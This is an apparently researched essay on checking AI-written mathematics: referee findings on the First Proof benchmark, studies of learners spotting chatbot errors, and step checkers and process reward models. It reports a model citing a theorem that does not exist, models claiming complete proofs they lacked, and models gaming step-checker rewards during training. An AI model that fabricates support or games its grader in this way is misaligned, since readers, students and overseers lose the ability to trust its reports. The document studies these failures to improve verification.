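The referees often saw solutions that treated routine steps in great detail and the hard step too briefly. In a problem from algebraic combinatorics, the UCLA harness explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. That proof was correct, so the detail only wasted the reader's time. The habit was more serious in a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote clearly and at length about the easy material, then gave the most important step one vague paragraph.

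That paragraph used "standard arguments" to justify the claim, but the referees found that these were not enough. Like "it is easy to see that", the phrase can hide most of the difficulty.

Some citations pointed to papers that do not contain the claimed result. The clearest example came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the geometry problem that no system solved. The model cited a theorem that was almost the same as the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Everything after the citation was valid, so a reader who trusted it would have accepted the whole proof.

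A citation can also be real but misquoted. On the random equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a published result that holds for almost every starting state as if it held for every one. That difference is what made the problem hard. The editors warn that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

Other solutions went wrong at the start. Momus tried to prove that the answer to one question was no when it was yes, and in another problem it made up a definition of the central concept. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem than the one required. A referee can reject such work quickly by comparing its first page with the question.

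Quick tests also expose some false inequalities. On Guth's problem, Momus stated two inequalities between quantities that depend on the sizes of two boxes. One referee considered scaling both boxes by a factor c, which multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. The right side is larger when c is large enough, and the left side is larger when c is close enough to zero, so no inequality of this kind can hold at every scale.

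Finally, many solutions gave too little credit to earlier work. Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about paper Möbius bands followed a published proof almost line by line in places, even using the same labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Gilbert says in *First Proof, Second Proof*, a behind-the-scenes account, that proofs had to cite everything properly. In practice, however, poor citations could not lower a comprehensible and correct solution's grade below minor revisions. The Möbius solution therefore passed, although a journal would probably have rejected it at once if a human had submitted it.

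### Marks below zero

These verdicts treated a false claim of a complete proof no worse than an honest partial result. On Guth's problem, ProofCouncil acknowledged that its result was partial, while ChatGPT based its proof on an invented theorem, and both were rejected. OpenAI's prompt included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which may have encouraged the model to claim success.

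For its third batch, in October 2026, First Proof therefore introduced negative marks for incorrect solutions. Referees also gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). The marks ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it averaged at least 0.5 (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). A solution that gets 1 from two referees and −1 from a third fails, because its average is only 1/3.

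A penalty for wrong solutions affects when a system should answer rather than abstain. Suppose a correct solution scores 1, a wrong one scores −w and no solution scores 0. If the system has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − w(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than w/(1 + w). With no penalty, any chance of success makes answering worthwhile. With w = 1, the system should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With w = 1/2, the threshold falls to one third.

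Suppose that w = 1 and that a system has a 90% chance of solving each of five problems and a 20% chance of solving each of another five. If it answers all ten, it can expect 5 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.6 = 1 point. If it leaves out the hard five, it can expect 4 points, and the referees would read 0.5 wrong solutions on average instead of 4.5. But the expected number of correct solutions would fall from 5.5 to 4.5, so guessing still raises a headline score that counts only solved problems.

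The rule helps only if a system can estimate its own chance of being correct. A system that estimates its chance at 90% when it is really 30% will answer and lose 0.4 points on average. The designers also have to build the option of abstaining into the harness or the prompt, because a model that has not been told about the penalty has no basis for changing its behaviour.

Siege, a harness from Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, was one of the five entrants. It abstained on five of the ten problems and scored zero on each. Based on the totals that Jiang and colleagues give, three or four of its five submitted solutions were correct. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's entry, submitted all ten and got seven right. If every correct solution had scored exactly 1 and every other submission −1, Astra would have finished with 4 points and Siege with 1 or 3. Abstaining may still have been sensible for Siege,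 since nobody knows how its missing solutions would have scored, but each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

ProofCouncil again did best, with nine correct solutions for $1,888, or about $210 each. GPT-6 Astra produced seven for $36, or about $5 each. First Proof (2026) reports that both systems solved two more problems than in June, apparently counting the one ProofCouncil lost to server errors as solved. The two batches contained different problems, and ten problems are too few for a precise comparison. Humanize, a harness built on the downloadable model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted had major errors.

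The separate marks showed weaknesses that a count of correct solutions would miss. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average mark for exposition. A correct proof that is hard to follow is of limited use to a mathematician and harder to mark.

### What marking costs and where markers disagree

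Thirty referees spent two days on the 39 solutions in the second batch. That is about 1.5 working days of expert time per solution, or between half and three quarters of a day for each referee's report. This excludes the time the organisers spent finding referees and the editors spent reaching verdicts. Scientific American reports that First Proof paid its graders, and that normal journal review of a proof takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the work "kind of a painful, thankless task".

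Correct solutions can take as long to check as wrong ones. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. The UCLA harness's solution to a problem about lattices was essentially flawless, yet one referee found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Long, poorly organised proofs increase the risk of false acceptance even when experts do the marking, because a tired referee may miss an error.

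The editors' summaries also describe disagreements. Referees debated whether ProofCouncil's solution to the matroid problem needed major revisions or should be rejected. The proof relied on a supposedly known fact, but neither of the papers it cited proved that fact in general. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but agreed that one would take substantial work. In the terms used for S4, they could not tell whether they had found an error or a gap. The editors rejected the solution. One referee placed ChatGPT's solution to a problem about operator algebras between major revisions and rejection, because the strategy worked but the main technical result had no proof.

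Neither dispute affected whether a solution passed, and neither did a milder one in which one referee called a solution essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions. But some answers were close to the line between passing and failing, which is why Scientific American gave the best system's total as six or seven. Opinions on style varied more. On one topology problem, some referees thought ProofCouncil's solution came closest to how a mathematician would write, while others chose ChatGPT's.

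Expert marking at this pace cannot keep up with what models now produce. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 mathematical preprints in a single day in October 2026. Within days, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. About 42% of the preprints came with a complete computer-checked proof, leaving roughly 216 without one. Refereeing those to First Proof's standard, at 1.5 working days each, would take more than 300 days of specialists' time, and longer if the proofs exceed First Proof's 12-page limit.

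## What learners notice when an explanation is wrong

First Proof's referees knew the field, so they could spend hours checking a doubtful step. Students who ask a model to explain square-root equations are usually new to the topic, so those who most need an explanation are often the least able to check it.

### Errors planted in a statistics chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed factual errors into some of its answers. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button below it for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it.

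Even so, a learner had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's institute. Participants who encountered errors correctly answered an average of 25% to 30% of the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for those who encountered none. Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the low scores suggest most did not notice. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though probably not enough to explain a gap of at least 30 points.

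Non-native English speakers and people who had rarely used chatbots reported fewer of the errors. Scores fell most among women and among participants who knew little statistics beforehand.

Learners find more errors when their task is to look for them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power-engineering students examined a solution by OpenAI's o1 model that contained three real errors. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none, for a total of 50 detections out of a possible 90, or 56%. These students had also studied the subject, unlike a beginner using the statistics chatbot.

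### When feedback helps

Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, compared with having no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they had just followed its wrong advice.

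In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from feedback. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant. Without feedback, an assistant that had given only wrong advice persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that had given only right advice persuaded them 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%.

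The difference between the experiments probably explains much of the disagreement. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, some assistants were wrong every time, so a few corrections were enough to discredit them. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right on some puzzles and wrong on others, so participants could not tell from its record which answers to reject. A student using a current model is in the same position as Shaw and Nave's participants, and may not get feedback until the homework comes back.

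### Two earlier trials and what has changed

Learners can also learn less by copying solutions, whether or not the solutions are right. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only books and notes, some could use an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and some could use a guarded version. The guarded version's prompt contained the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to ask for the student's own work first and to give hints but never the full solution.

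The table gives scores out of 100. For each of the two chatbot groups, the score is the average for the group without a chatbot plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded one raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

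Bastani and colleagues sent the ordinary chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time, made logical errors 42% of the time and arithmetic errors 8% of the time.

These errors do not seem to be the main reason for the lower exam scores. Each exam problem had a similar practice problem, so a student who had learned a false method from the chatbot should have done worse on the matching exam problem. Logical errors lowered practice scores, but Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that they also lowered exam scores. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, even though students should have caught them more easily. Both results suggest that students copied the answers without working through the steps. A chatbot that made no mistakes might therefore have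 harmed their learning too.

Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, asked an even older model, ChatGPT 3.5, for worked solutions to 75 algebra and statistics problems, to use as hints. On average, human checkers rejected 32% of the solutions. When the researchers took a majority vote over ten solutions to each problem, the error rate fell to 0–2% in algebra and 13% in statistics.

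They then tested the hints on 274 people recruited online. Scores rose by 17 percentage points with ChatGPT's hints, 11.6 with human tutors' hints and 1.9 with no hints. The difference between the two hint groups could be due to chance, and the ChatGPT group had more room to improve because it started about ten points lower. Participants saw only hints that had passed a human check, so the gains apply to correct explanations.

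Errors now appear to be much rarer. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British classroom trial in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a tutoring model from Google, and flagged factual errors in only five of its 3,617 draft messages, or 0.1%. In one, the model gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor corrected to 3. This rate is not directly comparable with the older ones, because a tutoring message can be a single question, which has fewer places to go wrong than a worked solution. It also omits any errors the tutors missed. No More Marking, an education company, points out that the tutors corrected the errors before students saw them, so the trial did not measure how uncorrected errors would have affected students.

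Rarer errors may also be harder to catch. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) reviews research showing that people monitor an automated aid less once it has proved reliable. A student who has read a hundred correct solutions has little reason to examine the next one closely.

### Why fluent text and a right answer mislead

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding an explanation made people more likely to accept right advice but not more likely to reject wrong advice. Participants followed right advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. If the explanations had helped people judge the advice, both rates would have risen.

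In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants used an AI system's suggestions to judge whether tutors' responses were correct. Adding written reasoning to the suggestions made participants less likely to reject wrong ones. Novices also followed the system more readily than experienced tutors did. This raised the novices' overall accuracy, because the system was usually right, but they also accepted more of its mistakes.

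People can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still follow bad advice often. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that learners noticed more logical errors when the chatbot gave shorter replies. They also tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply, so its warnings did not indicate which replies were wrong. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

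The evidence on right answers is less direct. Learners in the 2025 statistics study often saw no need to check a reply that did not conflict with what they already knew. A wrong number can create such a conflict. In a chat from *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11, and the student asked, "isnt it 12.167?" ChatGPT apologised and corrected itself. A student who had worked out x = 6 before reading the running solution would not have that reason to object.

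In one conversation recorded by Jones and colleagues, a human adviser gave a mistaken argument for the correct answer, and the participant accepted it. Feedback that gives only the correct answer would make that argument look sound.

Easy exercises can also teach learners to trust a right answer too much. In Pardos and Bhandari's study, every rejected hint had both a wrong answer and wrong steps, so learners could have caught them all with an answer key. On olympiad problems, the markers found that a right answer is much weaker evidence that the steps are valid.

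### A procedure for a non-expert

A learner needs a question whose answer is not already in the solution. Trattner distinguishes tasks that a person can complete by copying an assistant's verdict from tasks that require a check. A learner can answer "Is x = 6 right?" by copying, but has to apply the rule to answer "What would this rule give if I reversed the right-hand side?" The following procedure uses questions like the second one and requires little more than substitution.

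1. Substitute the answer into the original problem, and do the same with any candidate that the solution rejects. In the running example, this confirms 6 and gives the learner a sound reason for rejecting 1. S4 gives a different reason, which makes it worth a closer look.

2. Ask for the rule behind a doubtful step. Words such as "always" and "clearly" are good places to start, and so is a step with no calculation. For S4, the learner could ask the model to state the rule in general and say when it applies. The aim is to get a claim that the learner can test. A longer defence of the step may only be more persuasive.

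3. Try the rule on a changed problem. New numbers may not be enough, since S4 also picks the right root in other equations of the same form. It is better to change something that the rule ignores. S4 mentions the size of the roots but not the sign of the right-hand side, so the learner could reverse that side and get the twin, √(x + 3) = 3 − x. The rule picks 6 again, but substitution shows that only 1 works, so the rule is false.

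4. Compare the method with an independent source. A textbook chapter on equations with square roots should tell the reader to test every candidate in the original equation. A second answer from the same model is not independent, because it may repeat the mistake. The learner's own attempt may not be independent either. One student in *VArsity* solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's output, got the same wrong answer and did not know what to do next.

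The weakest point is choosing which step to doubt. A learner who doubts nothing will stop after the first check, which the running solution passes. Asking for the rule behind every step avoids this, but takes too long for a solution of several pages. Learners may also skip the comparison with another source. Those in the 2025 statistics study had a textbook and a search engine available but still reported few errors. In the 2026 study, shorter replies did not make learners consult other sources more often.

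The model's reply to the second question can also mislead. It may give the correct rule, that every candidate needs testing, even though the written solution used a false one. The learner would then have a sound method, but the reply would not show how the model originally reached 6.

A learner can also test a false rule on variations of a problem without finding the error. Suppose a solution relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The first forty values are all prime. The claim first fails at n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41 × 41.

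## Finding the first wrong step automatically

Learners are weakest at choosing which step to doubt, and there are too few experts to read every solution. A step checker, a model that scores each step or identifies the first wrong one, could help with both problems.

### The task and its score

A step checker receives a problem and a solution with steps 1 to n. It returns the number of the first wrong step, or "none" if every step is valid. For the running solution, the right output is 4.

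In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask only for the first error because careful markers could disagree about whether later steps are wrong. Suppose a step gives x = 2 when it should give x = 3, and the next step correctly doubles it to 4. The second step is correct algebra on a false value. Zheng and colleagues also count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution.

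The usual score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ac/(a + c), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker identifies the first wrong step and c is the share of correct solutions for which it returns "none". The score is low whenever either accuracy is low.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B located the first error in 4.4% of the flawed solutions to olympiad problems and accepted 88.1% of the correct ones. The harmonic mean of the two rates is 2 × 4.4 × 88.1 / (4.4 + 88.1) = 8.4, which reflects the model's failure to locate most errors better than the ordinary average of about 46. A checker that always returned "none" would have a harmonic mean of 0.

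The score gives a checker no credit for accepting a flawed solution by returning "none", or for naming step 5 when the error is in step 4. The second answer at least warns the reader that the solution contains an error.

### Training on human labels

Most early step checkers were process reward models, which estimate the probability that each step is correct. To train one, researchers need many solutions with a label on each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known collection, PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions.

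Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. Before starting the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

During training, the checker receives a solution up to the end of a step and predicts the probability r that the step is good. The penalty is −log r if the step's label is good and −log(1 − r) if it is bad. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11 if the label is good and 2.30 if it is bad. Training adjusts the checker to reduce the total penalty.

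A checker learns little from obvious mistakes, so Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current checker, which must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random. But only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer, so the checker was probably trained on few like the running example, which has a right answer and a false step.

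### Labels by continuation

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with an automatic test in *Math-Shepherd*. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it eight times, and compares the eight answers with the known correct answer. The step's "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Its "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation does and 0 otherwise.

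Suppose a model continues the running solution eight times from S3, which says that x = 1 or x = 6. Five continuations test both candidates and answer 6, while three give both numbers without testing them. S3 gets a soft label of 5/8 = 0.625 and a hard label of 1. When the model continues eight times from S4, which already states that x = 6, every continuation repeats this answer. S4 gets 1 on both labels, so the false step has a higher soft label than the valid step before it.

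The method measures the chance of reaching a right answer after a given step, so it can mislabel both wrong and valid steps. Suppose S2 contained a sign error and each continuation had a 10% chance of correcting it. At least one of four continuations would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, and at least one of eight with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57. With eight continuations, the hard label for this wrong step would therefore be "good" more often than not. A valid step in a difficult problem may also leave the model with only a 10% chance of finishing correctly. There would then be a 0.43 probability that all eight continuations fail, which would make both labels 0.

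Wang, Li and colleagues hand-labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions to check the method. With four continuations, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which the researchers attribute to wrong steps that pass by luck.

The method also uses a lot of computing, which *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces with a binary search. The program first generates continuations from the middle of the solution. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. With 8 continuations per step checked, a 16-step solution needs about 4 × 8 = 32 continuations instead of 16 × 8 = 128. In the running example, this search would find successful continuations at every step it checked and report no error.

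*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares checkers trained on different labels. The checker trained on human labels was best at finding the first wrong step, though its training set was the smallest, with 264,000 examples. The one trained on a judge model's labels came second, and the one trained on labels by continuation came last despite having the largest training set. But when the checkers chose the best of eight solutions, the one trained on labels by continuation beat the one trained on human labels. Researchers grade these choices by the final answer, and labels by continuation measure the chance of getting that answer right.

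Newer methods try to label validity directly. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) starts from symbolic solutions in which each step lists its supporting facts, the rule it applies and its conclusion, and labels each step by whether it is valid given the earlier steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model verify every step several times and combines the verdicts. This method requires neither human labelers nor an answer key, but a wrong step will be labeled correct if the model misses the error every time. Detailed step labels still seem hard to replace. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the checker with the most step-level training data located errors best, and one trained on automatically guessed labels did very poorly.

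### Numbers and written critiques

A process reward model reads the solution once and gives each step a score. A program then marks the first step that scores below a threshold, often 0.5, as the first wrong step. This is fast, but it doesn't show what the error is. The alternative is to ask an ordinary language model to critique each step in writing before it identifies the first wrong one.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. A model's solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The checker, a reasoning model called QwQ, tried θ = 30°, found that cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, and named the use of the identity as the first error. This critique is helpful because a reader can verify the counterexample without trusting the checker. For S4, a useful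 critique would likewise supply the twin equation, √(x + 3) = 3 − x.

A critique can also repeat a wrong calculation instead of redoing it. Zhou and colleagues often found this when they examined failures by Qwen3-8B, a small model. In one case, the model accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59.

### Choosing among several solutions

A program can also use step scores to choose among several solutions to the same problem. It first combines each solution's scores into one number. This can be their product, which estimates the probability that every step is correct, or their minimum, which is the score of the step rated least likely to be correct.

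Ranking solutions by the product of their step scores can give a different order from ranking them by their lowest step score. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.95, and another has three steps that score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70. The shorter solution has the higher product (0.63 against 0.60), but the longer one has the higher minimum (0.95 against 0.70). The choice of rule made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' results. When their checker selected from 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, its selection had the right answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the checker selected a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a majority vote.

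A program can also combine scores with voting. *Math-Shepherd* adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total. On 500 MATH problems, with 256 solutions to each from the model DeepSeek-67B, a plain vote was right 45.4% of the time, the checker alone 47.0% and the combination 48.1%.

These percentages count only final answers, so choosing the running solution would count as a success. They also depend on the checker being strong enough for the solutions it reads. *Math-Shepherd* reports that a small checker did worse than voting on a large model's solutions. The accuracy of the smallest checkers also tended to fall as the number of candidates rose, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the checker scores too highly.

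Lightman and colleagues give an example of a solution with a counting error that their checker missed. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The problem is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts 5 favourable outcomes out of 30 and answers 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she chose, and returning either one works, so the answer is 1/3.

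### Two tests of step checkers

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions by 12 models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of olympiad problems. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics located the first error in each. The researchers dropped about 30% of the solutions because no three out of five annotators agreed. Dropping them makes the labels more reliable but probably leaves out many of the hardest cases.

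The annotations also show why labels made by continuation get worse as problems get harder. Of the solutions that reached the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, one of the olympiad sets. The checker from *Math-Shepherd* scored 47.9 on GSM8K and 23.8 on Omni-MATH, while a checker trained on PRM800K scored 68.2 and 44.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, which wrote critiques, averaged 87.9 over the four collections, the best result at the time.

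*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made the task much harder. It uses 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which call for more than a short answer. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an unproved claim.

GPT-5 did best among 29 checkers, with a score of 69.7 for finding the first error. It scored 89.5 when it only had to separate flawed solutions from correct ones, so locating an error was much harder than detecting one. The best process reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on this test. Weak checkers failed mainly because they passed almost every step. For example, a model from ByteDance accepted a solution that treated two polynomials as identical after showing only that they were equal at one value of x.

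The ranking of the checkers roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, so newer models would probably score higher. Pandit and colleagues also found two things that helped the stronger checkers:

- Judging every step in turn, instead of naming the first error directly, raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. The same change lowered the ByteDance model's score from 45.2 to 33.6.
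- More reasoning before the verdict raised the score of the downloadable model gpt-oss-120B for judging individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a vote over as many as 16 quick checks brought no real gain.

### Valid solutions that look unusual

A checker can also be too harsh. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested three downloadable models on solutions to simple linear equations. Half of the solutions followed the standard method. The others took valid detours, such as doubling both sides of 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10. Some squared both sides, which was acceptable only if the solution later included a check of every candidate in the original equation. The running solution also squares both sides, but S4 omits this check.

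The models accepted 92% to 98% of the valid standard solutions but rejected 76% to 85% of the valid unusual ones, although the algebra was at school level. When asked to locate the first error or report that there was none, they answered correctly for 86% to 98% of all standard solutions, but for only 14% to 24% of all unusual ones. Voting often made the results worse. With seven checks per solution, gpt-oss-20B's accuracy at judging whether the steps of an unusual solution were valid fell from 54% to 31%, because most of the checks shared the same mistake.

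Extra training helped some models. After training on examples with detailed explanations, Phi-4-Reasoning correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 94% of the unusual solutions, up from 20%. But a different training set, combined with voting, led the same model to accept every solution, correct or not. The training examples used the same six kinds of detour as the test, so the 94% result may reflect familiarity with them. The study covers only linear equations, and its rejection rates may not carry over to other mathematics.

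### How strict a checker should be

Whether a checker is too lenient or too harsh depends on the material. The gpt-oss-20B model rejected 76% of the valid but unusual linear solutions. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, however, the same model at a low reasoning setting accepted 90.5% of the correct solutions in Hard2Verify and located the error in only 19.0% of the flawed ones. The model may respond partly to how familiar a step looks, which would explain both results.

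Zhou and colleagues tried to adjust a checker's strictness by changing the model's internal state, a long list of numbers. They suspected that a checker leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes its paragraph about that step, so they recorded the state at the paragraph break just before. They averaged the states that came before correct rejections and those that came before false acceptances, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the model's state during later checks made it stricter. On MATH solutions, Qwen3-8B passed up to a third fewer flawed solutions as correct. A similar adjustment in the other direction cut false rejections by up to 56.5%.

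When Zhou and colleagues applied each adjustment to every solution, the opposite mistake became more common, so they added a small classifier that first estimates whether a solution is correct and made the checker stricter or more lenient based on that estimate. The table shows their results on Hard2Verify. FARE-20B is a version of gpt-oss-20B trained further as a checker. Some rows average several runs, so their scores differ slightly from the harmonic mean of the percentages shown.

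| Checker | First error located | Correct solutions accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic prompt | 12.8% | 94.0% | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt asking it to be critical | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 |
| Critical prompt and a vote over eight checks | 18.8% | 92.1% | 31.2 |
| Critical prompt and internal adjustment | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 |
| FARE-20B with internal adjustment | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 |

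Asking Qwen3-8B to be critical helped it find more errors, but it also rejected more correct solutions. The same change improved FARE-20B's accuracy on both flawed and correct solutions, but the model still failed to locate the error in almost two thirds of the flawed ones.

### Where an error begins and where it shows

An early error may become obvious only several steps later. Suppose Ann has 4 more than twice as many marbles as Ben, and together they have 19. Step 2 of a solution has a = 2(b + 4) instead of a = 2b + 4, and step 4 correctly solves the resulting equation to get b = 11/3. A checker may accept step 2, which looks reasonable, and mark step 4 as the first error because Ben can't have a fraction of a marble. A student told that step 4 is wrong would look for an arithmetic mistake that isn't there.

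*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing a visible error back to where it began. For each step, a model judges whether the step follows from what came before and whether it can support the next step. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, the model breaks that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks again. It then lists up to five places where the error could have begun, rewrites each one, and checks whether the inconsistency disappears. It uses the results to choose the most likely source.

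On the 400 GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, the new method made only small gains over one that only checks forwards. With one model, both methods located the error in 68.1% of the flawed solutions. With another, the new method raised this from 71.0% to 76.8%, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 97.4% to 90.7%. The harmonic mean of these two rates rose by only about one point.

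The difference was larger on long chains of sums in which each result feeds into later ones. On the shortest chains, the new method scored 98.4 and the forward method 99.4. On the longest, they scored 56.5 and 46.6. Both methods became much less accurate on longer chains, but the new method did better relative to the forward method when an error could affect more later steps. A perfect checker would not need the extra work in the marble problem, because step 2 already contradicts the wording of the question.

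### Training a model against a step checker

Developers can use step scores to train the model that writes the solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many solutions, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. *Math-Shepherd* used its step checker to train Mistral-7B this way. The model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with a checker that scored only whole solutions produced smaller gains, to 81.8% and 31.3%.

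But the checker became less useful for judging the model it had helped train. Before training, choosing among 256 solutions by the checker's score gave the right answer to 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, the checker's score gave the right answer to 41.1% and the vote to 42.3%. The researchers suggest that the checker was too weak for the improved model. The model may also have learned to write wrong steps that this checker accepts, and these figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

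The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes two ways models exploit the scores during training. Some add many correct but unnecessary steps and others use very few, but neither increases the number of correct answers.

The scoring rules help explain this. If a program multiplies the step scores, ten steps scored 0.95 each give a total score of about 0.60, but the same work written as one step might score 0.95. If it adds or averages them, trivial steps that are certain to pass raise the total or hide a bad step.

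Models can also collect credit by repeating early steps known to earn partial marks, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes. In its example, a solution loses 0.3 points if it goes in circles without reaching the answer, and 0.5 if it has no boxed final answer. A looping solution with a step score of 0.4 would therefore keep only 0.1.

The same scheme ties the reward to the correct answer by giving 1.0 to any solution that boxes 117, whatever its steps score. This brings back the weakness of answer-only grading, since the running solution would earn the full reward.

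## Using a language model to grade a whole proof

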